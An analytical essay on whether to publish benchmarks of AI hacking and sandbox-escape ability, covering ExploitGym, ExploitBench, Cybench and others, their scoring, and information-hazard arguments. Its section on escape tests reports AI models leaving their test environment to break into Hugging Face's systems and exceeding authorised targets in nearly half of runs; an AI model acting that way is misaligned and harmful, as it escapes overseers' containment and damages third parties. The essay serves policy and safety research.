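# Publishing tests of AI hacking skill when the tasks can serve as attack instructions

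## What a test of AI hacking skill contains

An offensive-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack software or break out of an isolated environment. AI companies, universities and government institutes build these tests to find out how much a model would help criminals and how much it would help people who defend computer systems. The results help companies decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, for instance, needs tests to tell whether a model belongs in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. A model belongs there if it can, without human help, write working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

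A realistic test of AI hacking skill contains real software with real flaws, inputs that trigger the flaws and, in some cases, finished attacks. Publishing it lets outsiders check what companies claim about their models and helps defenders prepare. It may also teach attackers, give developers material for training models to carry out attacks, or spoil the test for later use. Some researchers would publish everything, some would keep the tests private, and others would publish some parts and hold back the rest, often until fixes are out.

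### Flaws, attacks and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that a person can use to break a security rule. For example, a program might write past the end of its reserved memory. The flaw does harm only through an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to do something concrete, such as running unauthorised code on another person's machine. A proof of vulnerability is an input that only triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program.

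Turning a crash into an exploit can be long and difficult, and some tests give credit for each stage. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chromium browser, scores agents by how far they get. According to Epoch AI, the lowest stage is reaching the flawed code, the next is causing a crash, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses.

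All 41 of those flaws are N-days, meaning publicly known vulnerabilities that usually have a fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that its maintainers do not yet know of or have not fixed. Test builders mostly prefer N-days because a test full of zero-days could be used to attack software that has no fix. But attackers can still exploit an N-day on machines without the fix, and the fix itself can help them find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

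The oldest format for testing hackers, human or AI, is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a security puzzle, and whoever recovers the string has solved the puzzle. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts current tests into five types: CTF puzzles, attacks on a single machine from start to finish, attacks across a network of machines, exploitation of catalogued real-world vulnerabilities, and tests of one phase of an attack. Tests without puzzles often use a flag too, because it is an easy way to check whether an attack worked.

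### One ExploitGym task from start to finish

ExploitGym is a useful example because it is large, close to real attacks and well documented. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), it began when a group at UC Berkeley and another at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany discovered that they were planning the same thing. The Berkeley group had already built CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on finding and analysing known flaws. Wang, Schiller and colleagues presented the joint result in *ExploitGym* in May 2026. The academic members designed the test, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to their models.

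The test evaluates an agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent starts with a set of files about one vulnerability in one program. These include the source code of the flawed version, the build files that turn this code into the exact program under attack, the compiled program and the script that launches it. The agent also gets a short description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers it. The official fix is part of the set too, but the agent does not get it by default, because a real attacker might not have it and because it shows where the flaw is. Evaluators can also withhold the description or the triggering input to measure how much each one helps.

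Besides this package, the test includes a running copy of the program, called the target, which the agent can reach only as an ordinary user could. The agent works out an attack, sends it to the target, reads the response and tries again. If it breaks the target, it can request a clean copy. The flag is stored on the target, where no legitimate use of the program can reach it. The test system generates the flag afresh, so the agent can't succeed by submitting a memorised string. An agent that submits the right flag has almost certainly run code with privileges it should not have had.

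Wang and colleagues require a further check before they count that as success. Old software tends to have more than one flaw, and an agent may exploit an easier one than the task intended or reuse a published exploit. So another AI agent, the judge, reads the run log (the record of what the agent under test did and saw) and decides whether the attack used the intended flaw.

There are 898 such tasks: 520 from ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects, 185 from the JavaScript engine that ExploitBench also uses, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. No earlier test that included exploitation had more than 200. The public set seems to be slightly smaller than the paper's. The Substack newsletter kenhuangus lists 869 tasks in version 1.0, with the code under the Apache-2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The 29-task difference can shift a score by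 at most about three percentage points.

### What the scores mean

With standard defences switched off and two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, 45 of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 solutions and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked.

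These figures exclude successful hacks that used a route other than the intended one. Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 flags that way, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210. Excluding them makes sense for comparing models on the same flaw, but the total number of flags is arguably a better measure of how dangerous a model is. The two-hour time limit also lowered the scores. When given six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

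Scores can also be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues compared their two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly passed the other two, in which the attack had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's results, so a handful of its 157 passes may be wrong.

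Later scores are higher, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 42.4% for that model, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave 25.95% for GPT-5.5, which had scored 13.4% in the paper a month before. The size of the set can't explain the difference, because 25.95% corresponds to 233 of 898 tasks. Something else about the runs must have differed, perhaps the time limit, the instructions or the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task and expected that more attempts or resources would raise the scores. A trend line from the May paper to the September announcement would therefore reflect both better models and more generous test conditions.

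All of these scores come from models without their usual restraints. When Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on GPT-5.5, every attempt failed, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. So the published tasks are of little use to someone with an ordinary account and a well-guarded model, but someone with an open-weight model has no such filter to get past. GLM-5.1, the one open-weight model in the May results, solved only four tasks, but a later version, GLM 5.3, wrote the Firefox exploits in Lee's experiment.

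### The parts, and who gains from each

An evaluator who has built a test like ExploitGym could publish at least seven separate things. The table lists the main use of each for four kinds of reader.

| Part | Scientist | Defender | Attacker | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores | A claim to compare with others, but not to check | Warning of what attacks to expect, and how soon | A guide to which model to use | Evidence for a release decision |
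| Task descriptions | A view of what the score measures | Kinds of flaw to look for first | A shortlist of flaws worth attention | Topics to train on, or to filter out |
| Runnable environments | The means to repeat the test | A safe place to try out defences | A ready-made practice range | A place for a model to practise |
| Graders | A check that successes are real | A check that a fix stops the attack | Quick feedback on an attack in progress | An automatic reward signal for training |
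| Triggering inputs | The same starting point for every model | A way to see whether a system has the flaw | The first step of an exploit | Examples of how flaws come to light |
| Run logs | Evidence of why an agent succeeded or failed | Traces that monitoring could look for | Partial or complete attacks to adapt | Worked examples for a model to imitate |
| Reference solutions | Proof that a task is solvable | Proof of how serious a flaw is | A finished exploit | Answers that can leak into training data |

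Aggregate scores can be published with little risk. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of the company's test suites, while its predecessor solved 34. An attacker can learn from these scores which model is better at hacking, but not how to hack. The scores also show scientists a large change, but not whether the challenges were realistic or the grading was sound.

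Grading sometimes goes wrong. Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source hacking frameworks, programs that steer a language model through an attack, on a common set of challenges. Eight of them reported a flag that did not exist at least once, typically because the agent had mistaken similar-looking text for one. Using a stronger model did not eliminate the problem. An evaluator who accepted these reports without checking would have published inflated scores, so there is a good scientific case for releasing the grader. An attacker learns very little from a grader alone. The risk comes from combining it with a runnable environment, because the pair can score any number of attempts without a human, which is roughly what a developer needs to train a model by trial and error.

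Building the environments is mostly labour. Every flaw in ExploitGym was already public, but Wang and colleagues still had to find compatible versions of old tools, repair broken builds, and recompile programs whose public versions stop at the first memory error. Only 185 of 403 candidate browser flaws made it into the set. Anyone who downloads the set is spared that work, whether they want to study the flaws or exploit them.

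Wang and colleagues argue that the set poses no immediate risk because all the data came from public sources and every flaw had a fix before they included it, so a reader gains at most convenience. This is mostly right, but the team also added new material. For vulnerabilities that people had found by reading code, the public record included no triggering input, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. These inputs are far from being exploits, but they give a reader more than a description. The argument also assumes that people have installed the available fixes, and Lee's Firefox experiment shows how much can happen before they do.

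Some of the kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include complete exploits and explanations of how they work. Wang and colleagues cut each exploit down to code that only triggers the bug, and removed the details of the attack from the description. This protects the test much more than it protects Linux users, because an agent given the finished exploit would have nothing left to do, while the full versions were already public. Making the same cuts to an unpublished exploit would be a real safety measure.

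Reference solutions are the evaluators' own working answers, and not every test has them for all its tasks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, built tasks from 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485, and had agents detect, exploit or patch them. They wrote and verified code for both the exploits and the patches, so they know that their tasks have solutions. ExploitGym has no reference exploit for many of its tasks, since writing hundreds of them would be extremely hard. Nobody knows what a perfect score on it would be, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. In the May experiments all the models together, including some six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks. A score of 42.4% on the full set would be about 380, so many of the tasks that no model solved in May evidently did have solutions. Tasks without reference exploits also have no answers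 to leak, and Wang and colleagues mention that the lack of complete solutions helps against contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data.

The information given to the agent can also vary in detail, and BountyBench (Zhang et al.) uses this to set the difficulty of its tasks. An agent given no information has to find an unknown flaw, as in the hunt for a zero-day, while one given full information has to exploit a specific bug. A hint that helps the agent also helps anyone who downloads the task. So the version of a task that measures a weak model in the most detail would also help a weak attacker most.

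Run logs are, I'd say, the hardest part to judge in advance, because the evaluators do not write them.

 

An agent looking for one flaw may find another, as happened 159 times in the two best ExploitGym results. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on flaws from the previous three months, the model found and used two zero-days, which the company says it is reporting to the maintainers. A log from a test made entirely of N-days can therefore contain an attack that no fix yet stops. Wang and colleagues promise to withhold any such discovery until a fix is available or the standard 90 days have passed. They also warn that a skilled attacker could complete an agent's half-finished exploit.

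Peng and colleagues released more than 1,500 logs, which over 15 researchers had spent four months reading. Their challenges came from an existing public set, so releasing the logs carried less risk. Sharing logs also helps others check results without rerunning the tasks. By the ExploitGym paper's estimates, one pass through all 898 of its tasks with GPT-5.5 costs about $31,000, which many university groups can't spend on checking someone else's result.

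In some tests, the log of a successful run may be the only solution that exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an agent to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one called Zero Energy, whose builders reviewed its security and did not deliberately plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra still got through it in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. AISI could publish that count alone, or also publish the network but withhold the logs.

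### Tests of escape

An escape test has the same parts as any other, but its target is the isolation that evaluators rely on. Evaluators usually run agents inside containers, which are sealed-off compartments on a shared machine, or inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Wang and colleagues kept each ExploitGym agent in a container and blocked nearly all of its internet access. Publishing a way out of a common type of container endangers every test that relies on that type, including tests of models far more capable than the one that found the escape.

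Such failures have already happened outside escape tests. Decipher reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated on ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is also no sharp line between the two kinds of test. In ExploitGym's kernel tasks, the agent starts inside a restricted compartment and has to get out of it to reach the flag, so publishing those tasks is close to publishing an escape test.

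Some escape results measure a model's tendency to escape rather than its ability to. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests, even though it was better at finding vulnerabilities. After the July incident, OpenAI built a similar test using very hard or impossible tasks. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Publishing these percentages doesn't help an attacker, but they don't measure whether a model could escape if told to. To test that, evaluators need an enclosure with a real weakness, and a successful run produces a log of how to exploit it.

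## The case for publishing the tests

People who would publish a whole test, including the runnable environments and often the solutions, argue that a result outsiders cannot reproduce has little scientific value. They also argue that outsiders must be able to check AI companies' claims about their models, because governments and software makers act on those claims, and that defenders need early warning. In their view, publishing does little harm because the software flaws used in these tests are already public and have fixes, and anyone skilled enough to misuse the tests could build similar ones. The evidence for the benefits is much stronger than the evidence that the harm is small.

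### Full disclosure

Security researchers were arguing about whether to publish instructions for exploiting software flaws long before AI could exploit any. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* after a year in which five computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) had done billions of dollars of damage. Culp called the worms' creators criminals, but thought that security researchers had given them blueprints. Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard for how people might use them. A University of Fribourg page on the essay quotes its central claim, that such instructions had been widely available for every flaw the worms used.

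The security researcher Bruce Schneier answered a month later in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), accusing Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws. In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), he called publishing the details of flaws "a damned good idea". He argued that secrecy makes sense only if hackers can't find the flaws themselves and software companies will spend time and money fixing flaws that the public doesn't know about. He thought both assumptions were false.

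Only part of this applies to AI tests. Schneier's point about public pressure mostly doesn't apply to tests built from N-days, because the software company has already issued a fix. His argument applies better to the AI companies, which now hold information that nobody else can examine. Culp's objection also applies, because it was about instructions, not the news that a flaw existed. A test task with a running target and an input that triggers the flaw is somewhere between that kind of news and instructions.

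### Why three teams released their tests

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford give the fullest defence of publishing an AI hacking test in *Cybench*, which released 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional-level competitions, each with a working solution script. They compare an AI hacking agent to Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points before a criminal does. Criminals can use Metasploit too, but defenders have adopted it widely and few people want it withdrawn. The team adds that other groups had already released similar agents and tests, so one more would add little risk, and that governments thinking about regulating AI were short of evidence. They also wanted other scientists to be able to reproduce the work. They say hiding the code can make that impossible, although publishing it doesn't guarantee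 that a result is right.

They also cite an older argument that restrictions hurt the law-abiding most, since criminals can get equivalent tools on black markets.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such agents to break into real systems, and that the release might speed up the development of stronger ones. Part of their reassurance was that the agents of 2024 were weak. Without hints, none of them solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken humans almost 25 hours. That reassurance no longer holds, because Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

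A year after Cybench, Zhang and colleagues gave the same reasons for publishing BountyBench, and they also published their run logs. They added one new reason, that the patching tasks favour defenders, but their results only partly support it. The three commercial coding agents they tested patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5% to 57.5%. The five agents the team built did about equally well at both, patching 35% to 60% and exploiting 37.5% to 67.5%. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the release may therefore depend on the software that people put around the model.

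In *HackWorld*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, on 36 web-hacking challenges. The best agent solved 11.1%, which is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Their case for release is similar but shorter: defenders and policymakers need to understand these abilities, comparable tests are already public, and science requires transparency. They also point out that the targets run in containers, which protects the rest of the internet during a test but doesn't limit what a reader might learn from the files. All 36 challenges came from existing public sets, including eight from Cybench, so openness allowed the team to build a new test that gave attackers hardly any new challenges.

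All three teams argue that their release adds little to what others have already released, and each was probably right. But the same argument will justify every small step. In less than two years, the published tasks went from puzzles, of which models could solve only those that took humans a few minutes, to browser flaws for which Google pays $10,000 per working exploit. Researchers who reason this way could end up publishing something quite dangerous without anyone having decided to.

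### Checking a company's claims

When Zhang, Perry and colleagues built Cybench, AISI and OpenAI already had CTF tests of their own, but kept them closed, so nobody else could run them. The drawback became obvious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations to secure their software. Schneier and David Lie protested in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the public had received "remarkably little" with which to judge the decision. Anthropic had said, for instance, that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the cases they reviewed, but not how often the model raised a false alarm. If a model reports thousands of false flaws along with the real ones, many skilled people are still needed to sort them.

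Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate results, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. These proposals fall well short of publishing the tests, so someone could support all of them and still want the exploits kept private.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when the company released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure it. They had instead set the model to find zero-days and build exploits for them, which showed what it could do but gave no precise number to compare with other models. Outsiders also can't check such results while the flaws are still secret. In the month or so after the release, two academic groups produced harder tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

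David Brumley, who built ExploitBench with Seunghyun Lee, writes on the site of the security company Bugcrowd that people kept asking whether Mythos was the end of human security work or mere hype. He wanted to "gather data, not make hype". *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives an agent a flawed version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, along with the official fix, and allows it 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. The defences that protect ordinary users stay on. The agent can earn 16 capabilities in five tiers, which range from crashing the program to controlling it fully. Two tiers between those extremes concern the engine's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain this kind of damage. The agent must first control memory inside the sandbox and then read or change memory outside it.

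An ordinary program grades the submissions, with no AI judge. It repeats each attempt three times with the memory rearranged, so an exploit that relies on a copied address fails. Anyone else who runs the same submission should therefore get the same grade, which is an advantage over ExploitGym.

Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and on 16 when the test software prompted it along the way. Anthropic's figure of 21 combines the two conditions, so it reflects six attempts at each flaw instead of three. None of the eight publicly available models achieved this on any flaw under either condition. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software, and on two according to the later leaderboard. These results are already dated. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page lists 78% for a later model, Claude Fable 5, though that is probably an average over the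 16 capabilities and not the share of flaws it fully exploited.

Lee and Brumley published their code, their environments and the run logs of the public models, but not the logs of Mythos Preview. Two discrepancies show why publishing logs matters. Brumley announced on the Bugcrowd site that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox for around half of the flaws. According to the paper, it did so for two of the 41 and got as far as controlling memory *inside* the sandbox for 22, so the announcement probably mixes up the two tiers. Readers can check this in the logs. The second discrepancy is over who tested Mythos Preview. The paper states that Anthropic supplied free use of its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and logs to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Outsiders have no logs to consult here,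 although Mythos Preview's results are the ones people most wanted to check.

There is still some reason to withhold those logs. The flaws in ExploitBench were all N-days, but Brumley notes that at least one had no public exploit, so a log of Mythos Preview's success on it would contain an attack that had never been public.

The new tests helped outsiders settle an argument over whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Many of the earlier comparisons had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Some had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

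Epoch AI could not reach a firm answer on whether Mythos Preview was also much better at *finding* flaws, because no public test of that skill was hard enough. The researchers had to rely on other evidence, such as the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, which in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may only show that people were looking harder. The contrast between the two skills is about the best evidence that hard public tests are worth having.

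The index is weaker evidence for publishing every part of a test, because it also drew on private tests by AISI, OpenAI and Irregular, for which Epoch AI had little more than the scores. Published scores can be enough for a useful comparison, as long as people trust whoever ran the tests.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the field needs more public tests like these, covering more kinds of flaw and more stages of an attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came first on all three tests they report, so the company had a commercial reason to like them. But it also released the code and data for its own test, SCONE-bench, in which agents try to steal from simulated copies of smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). The latest version uses 12 real thefts.

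### Early warning

Cybench, a test published by a university group, gives some support to the claim that public tests inform governments. Within months of its publication, the people deciding about new models were relying on it. Zhang and colleagues report that by May 2025 it was the only open-source hacking test that the UK and US AI safety institutes used when they examined models before release, and that Anthropic had used it to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

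Governments, however, can also build private tests, as AISI has done. People without such an institute, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, depend on public information. Lee and Brumley suggest that a maintainer with many bug reports could have an agent work on each one and see how many tiers it reaches. The maintainer should first address flaws that the agent turns into full code execution, while reports where it gets only as far as a crash can wait.

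Defenders can also use public results to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to 12 months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which has a higher ExploitGym score, only four months later. A hospital deciding whether to install its updates faster needs only a score and a reason to believe it, not the runnable environments. But publishing the environments helps provide that reason, because warnings that nobody can check are easy to dismiss as marketing, and many people did dismiss the first ones about Mythos.

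### Whether attackers could build the tests themselves

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument for building offensive tests in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. (Zhuo also worked on HackWorld.) In their view, a shortage of skilled labour has protected most computer systems until now, because a criminal who needed months to prepare an attack would choose a valuable target over small ones. AI agents can try thousands of targets at little extra cost, so attacks are profitable even if most of them fail. They also argue that filters and safety training won't stop attackers who use open-weight models. They conclude that, since the attacks are coming anyway, defenders should learn to carry them out first.

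Zhuo and colleagues therefore call for tests that cover every stage of an attack. They would keep the resulting agents off the open internet by confining them to audited cyber ranges, release them in stages according to measured ability, and use the findings to train purely defensive agents that anyone could have. These are rules for the agents, and they don't propose any for who may download the tests. This gap is awkward because they also explain that a cyber range is a good place to train an attacker. If a realistic range were public, other people could use it to train the kind of agent that the rules are meant to confine.

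They also concede that good data on complex real-world attacks is hard to get, partly because releasing it raises ethical problems. If this scarcity holds back well-funded researchers, it presumably holds back some criminals too, which weakens the idea that attackers can make their own tests.

Like ExploitGym, other sets of real flaws took a lot of work to build. Zhang and colleagues worked from bug reports, which they found often left out steps. The team had to install each old system, fill its databases, reproduce the flaw, write a working exploit and check that it ran reliably. A single addition could take tens of hours. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of attacks on web applications, likewise describes reproducing the exploits as a job for specialists. Zhang and colleagues report that each of its tasks took between five and 24 hours to verify. For all 40 tasks,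 that comes to between 200 and 960 hours, or roughly one to six months of full-time work for one person.

The argument that "capable attackers can build this themselves" holds for the most capable attackers, such as intelligence services, which would hardly notice such a saving. It holds less well for the attacker who most worries Zhuo and colleagues, a technically skilled criminal who wants money and is short of labour. Even that criminal may not want the full set, since breaking into one company takes one good exploit rather than 40 old ones. The full set is most useful to someone who wants to measure or improve an attacking agent.

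AI is reducing the work needed to build these tests, which somewhat weakens the objection that publishing them saves attackers labour. Zhang and colleagues note that agents can already do part of the work of adding tasks. Lee and Brumley wrote a script that assembles a V8 test environment from a bug's identifier. As such tools spread, a finished set of old flaws will save attackers less and less work. But publishing such a tool saves them work on flaws that nobody has yet put into a test, including recent ones that many users haven't patched.

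Demand from AI companies is a rough check on how much the packaging is worth. Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, builds training environments for leading AI companies out of real open-source flaws. Brumley writes there that collecting vulnerable programs is the easy part, and that the hard part is choosing the right tasks and building graders that a model can't trick. Bugcrowd sells this service, so it has an interest in making it sound hard. Still, some AI companies use its environments even though they have plenty of engineers and the same access to public bug reports as everyone else.

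## The case for withholding the tests

People who would keep hacking tests private start from the fact that nobody can take back a published file. They add that evaluators can report a score without releasing the tasks behind it, that ready-made tasks save attackers work, and that a test soon stops measuring ability once its answers are public. Their case is strong for finished exploits and for flaws that have no fix yet, but weaker for environments built from old, fixed flaws, which make up much of what researchers have published so far.

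### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he distinguishes apply to hacking tests.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a hacking test, those details are the reference exploits, the triggering inputs and the logs of successful runs. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone. Even proof that something is possible can help an attacker, because it shows that the attempt is worth making. A bare score can therefore be an idea hazard even if the tasks are withheld.

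An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the most effective ones. Defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses do part of that search for the adversary.

A published test can help attackers even when the software flaws it uses are already public, because it confirms that those flaws work. *CVE-Bench* gives the usual defence of publishing in its impact statement, that the flaws are public anyway. It started from every flaw that a US government database had published in a six-week period of 2024, and kept 40 that were critical, affected free web software and could be reproduced. Anyone can sort the database by severity, so the list reveals little about which flaws are critical, but an attacker would otherwise have to try the flaws to find out whether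 they work.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harm. He also warns that restrictions have often served the people who hold the secrets, and that clumsy attempts at suppression tend to backfire because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. A company that announces its test is too dangerous to release, for example, may attract more attention than one that quietly uploads it.

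### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare the two effects. The paper followed OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2, which the company feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from the debate over software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this risky because software flaws are unusually easy to fix.

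The first question is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another. They would get the bare facts about an N-day. A skilled criminal could build a working copy of the vulnerable system but might not bother. Attackers often would not get an exploit that an AI agent invented during a test.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing or that the work adds little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Cybench, BountyBench and HackWorld all rely partly on that excuse. By this standard, they would have to defend publishing hacking tests in general, including the much harder ones that came later. Supporters of publication can reply that a single team doesn't set policy for the field, and that its restraint achieves little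 if someone else publishes an equivalent test.

The next factor is how well each side can understand and use what it reads. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Finished exploit code extends this zone to "script kiddies", amateurs who run programs that other people wrote.

AI agents probably make published tasks usable by even more people. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that attacking now takes much less skill because the agent supplies much of it. They cite JadePuffer, a July 2026 case, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) Someone who downloads a runnable task can hand it to an agent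 without understanding how the task works.

Happe and colleagues think developers should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. They also suggest that review boards examine the most dangerous work before publication. They are writing about attack agents, but the rule is easy to extend to tests. It is hard to apply because someone has to measure both effects, and they give no method for doing so. They acknowledge that the rule contradicts the hacker tradition of full disclosure and don't claim to resolve the conflict.

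Defenders also have to learn from a public test to benefit from it. Google would learn little from a test of browser flaws it has already fixed. A volunteer who maintains a small program might learn more, but is less likely to have the time and money to run the test.

The last group of factors covers whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Here Shevlane and Dafoe give the most support to the case for publishing, because they think that disclosing software flaws often favours defence. A fix usually takes weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Building owners could fix it only by giving up the master-key system.

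But as with Schneier's argument about public pressure, this helps little when a test is built from N-days, because the fixes are already out. Building a test can lead to new fixes, of course. The team behind *MobileCybench* (2026) came across 23 unreported flaws in mobile applications and told the maintainers privately, which it could have done without publishing the test. (It did publish most of the test, but held back its agents' exploits and run logs.)

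Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out every benefit of publication except security. Publishing a test could therefore be a net harm in their analysis but still be worthwhile because it advances science or keeps AI companies honest.

### Why release is hard to judge in advance

A published test stays the same while the agents that people can run on it improve. When the *CVE-Bench* team released its tasks in March 2025, it reported that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of the flaws. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that improve themselves, cites a figure of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. As with Cybench, agents' weakness stopped being reassuring within a year or two, but the files stayed public.

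Withholding the tests leaves more options open, since the evaluator can still publish them later. However, a warning is most useful when it is early. The harm from release is also limited because an old flaw gives attackers fewer targets as people update their software.

The 90% figure may be too high because GPT-5.3-Codex took version 1.0 of the test. According to *CyberEvolver*, a later audit found problems with how that version judged success, and the test's builders corrected them in version 2.0. This supports publishing tests, since outsiders would have had much less chance of finding those mistakes in a private one.

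### A score without the evidence

An early study shows what can go wrong when researchers report a score but withhold the evidence. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 N-days, which they call one-day vulnerabilities. They gave an agent the official description of each flaw, a terminal, a web browser and web search. Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it had five attempts at each, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none.

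The agent took only 91 lines of code, but its instructions to the model were long and detailed. Fang and colleagues showed OpenAI their findings before publication, and the company asked them not to release those instructions. They agreed, but offered to share the instructions on request.

Rohlf objected within days in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official database entries. An agent with web search could have looked them up. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data. The model is therefore unlikely to have remembered the answers to those, but it could still have found them during the test. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because it lacked a detail that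 the public exploits contained.

Nobody outside the team could settle the matter, because the team had published no data, code or model outputs. Rohlf added that secrecy deprives only defenders, since one should assume that criminals already have similar tools. In their own paper, Fang and colleagues could not explain why another group's agent did so much worse than theirs, because that group had not released its details either.

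An evaluator can report a score without publishing the task, but readers may not know what the score means. In this case, the secrecy also seems to have protected very little, because the attacks for those 11 flaws were already public. Readers could have used the run logs to check whether the agent copied its attacks.

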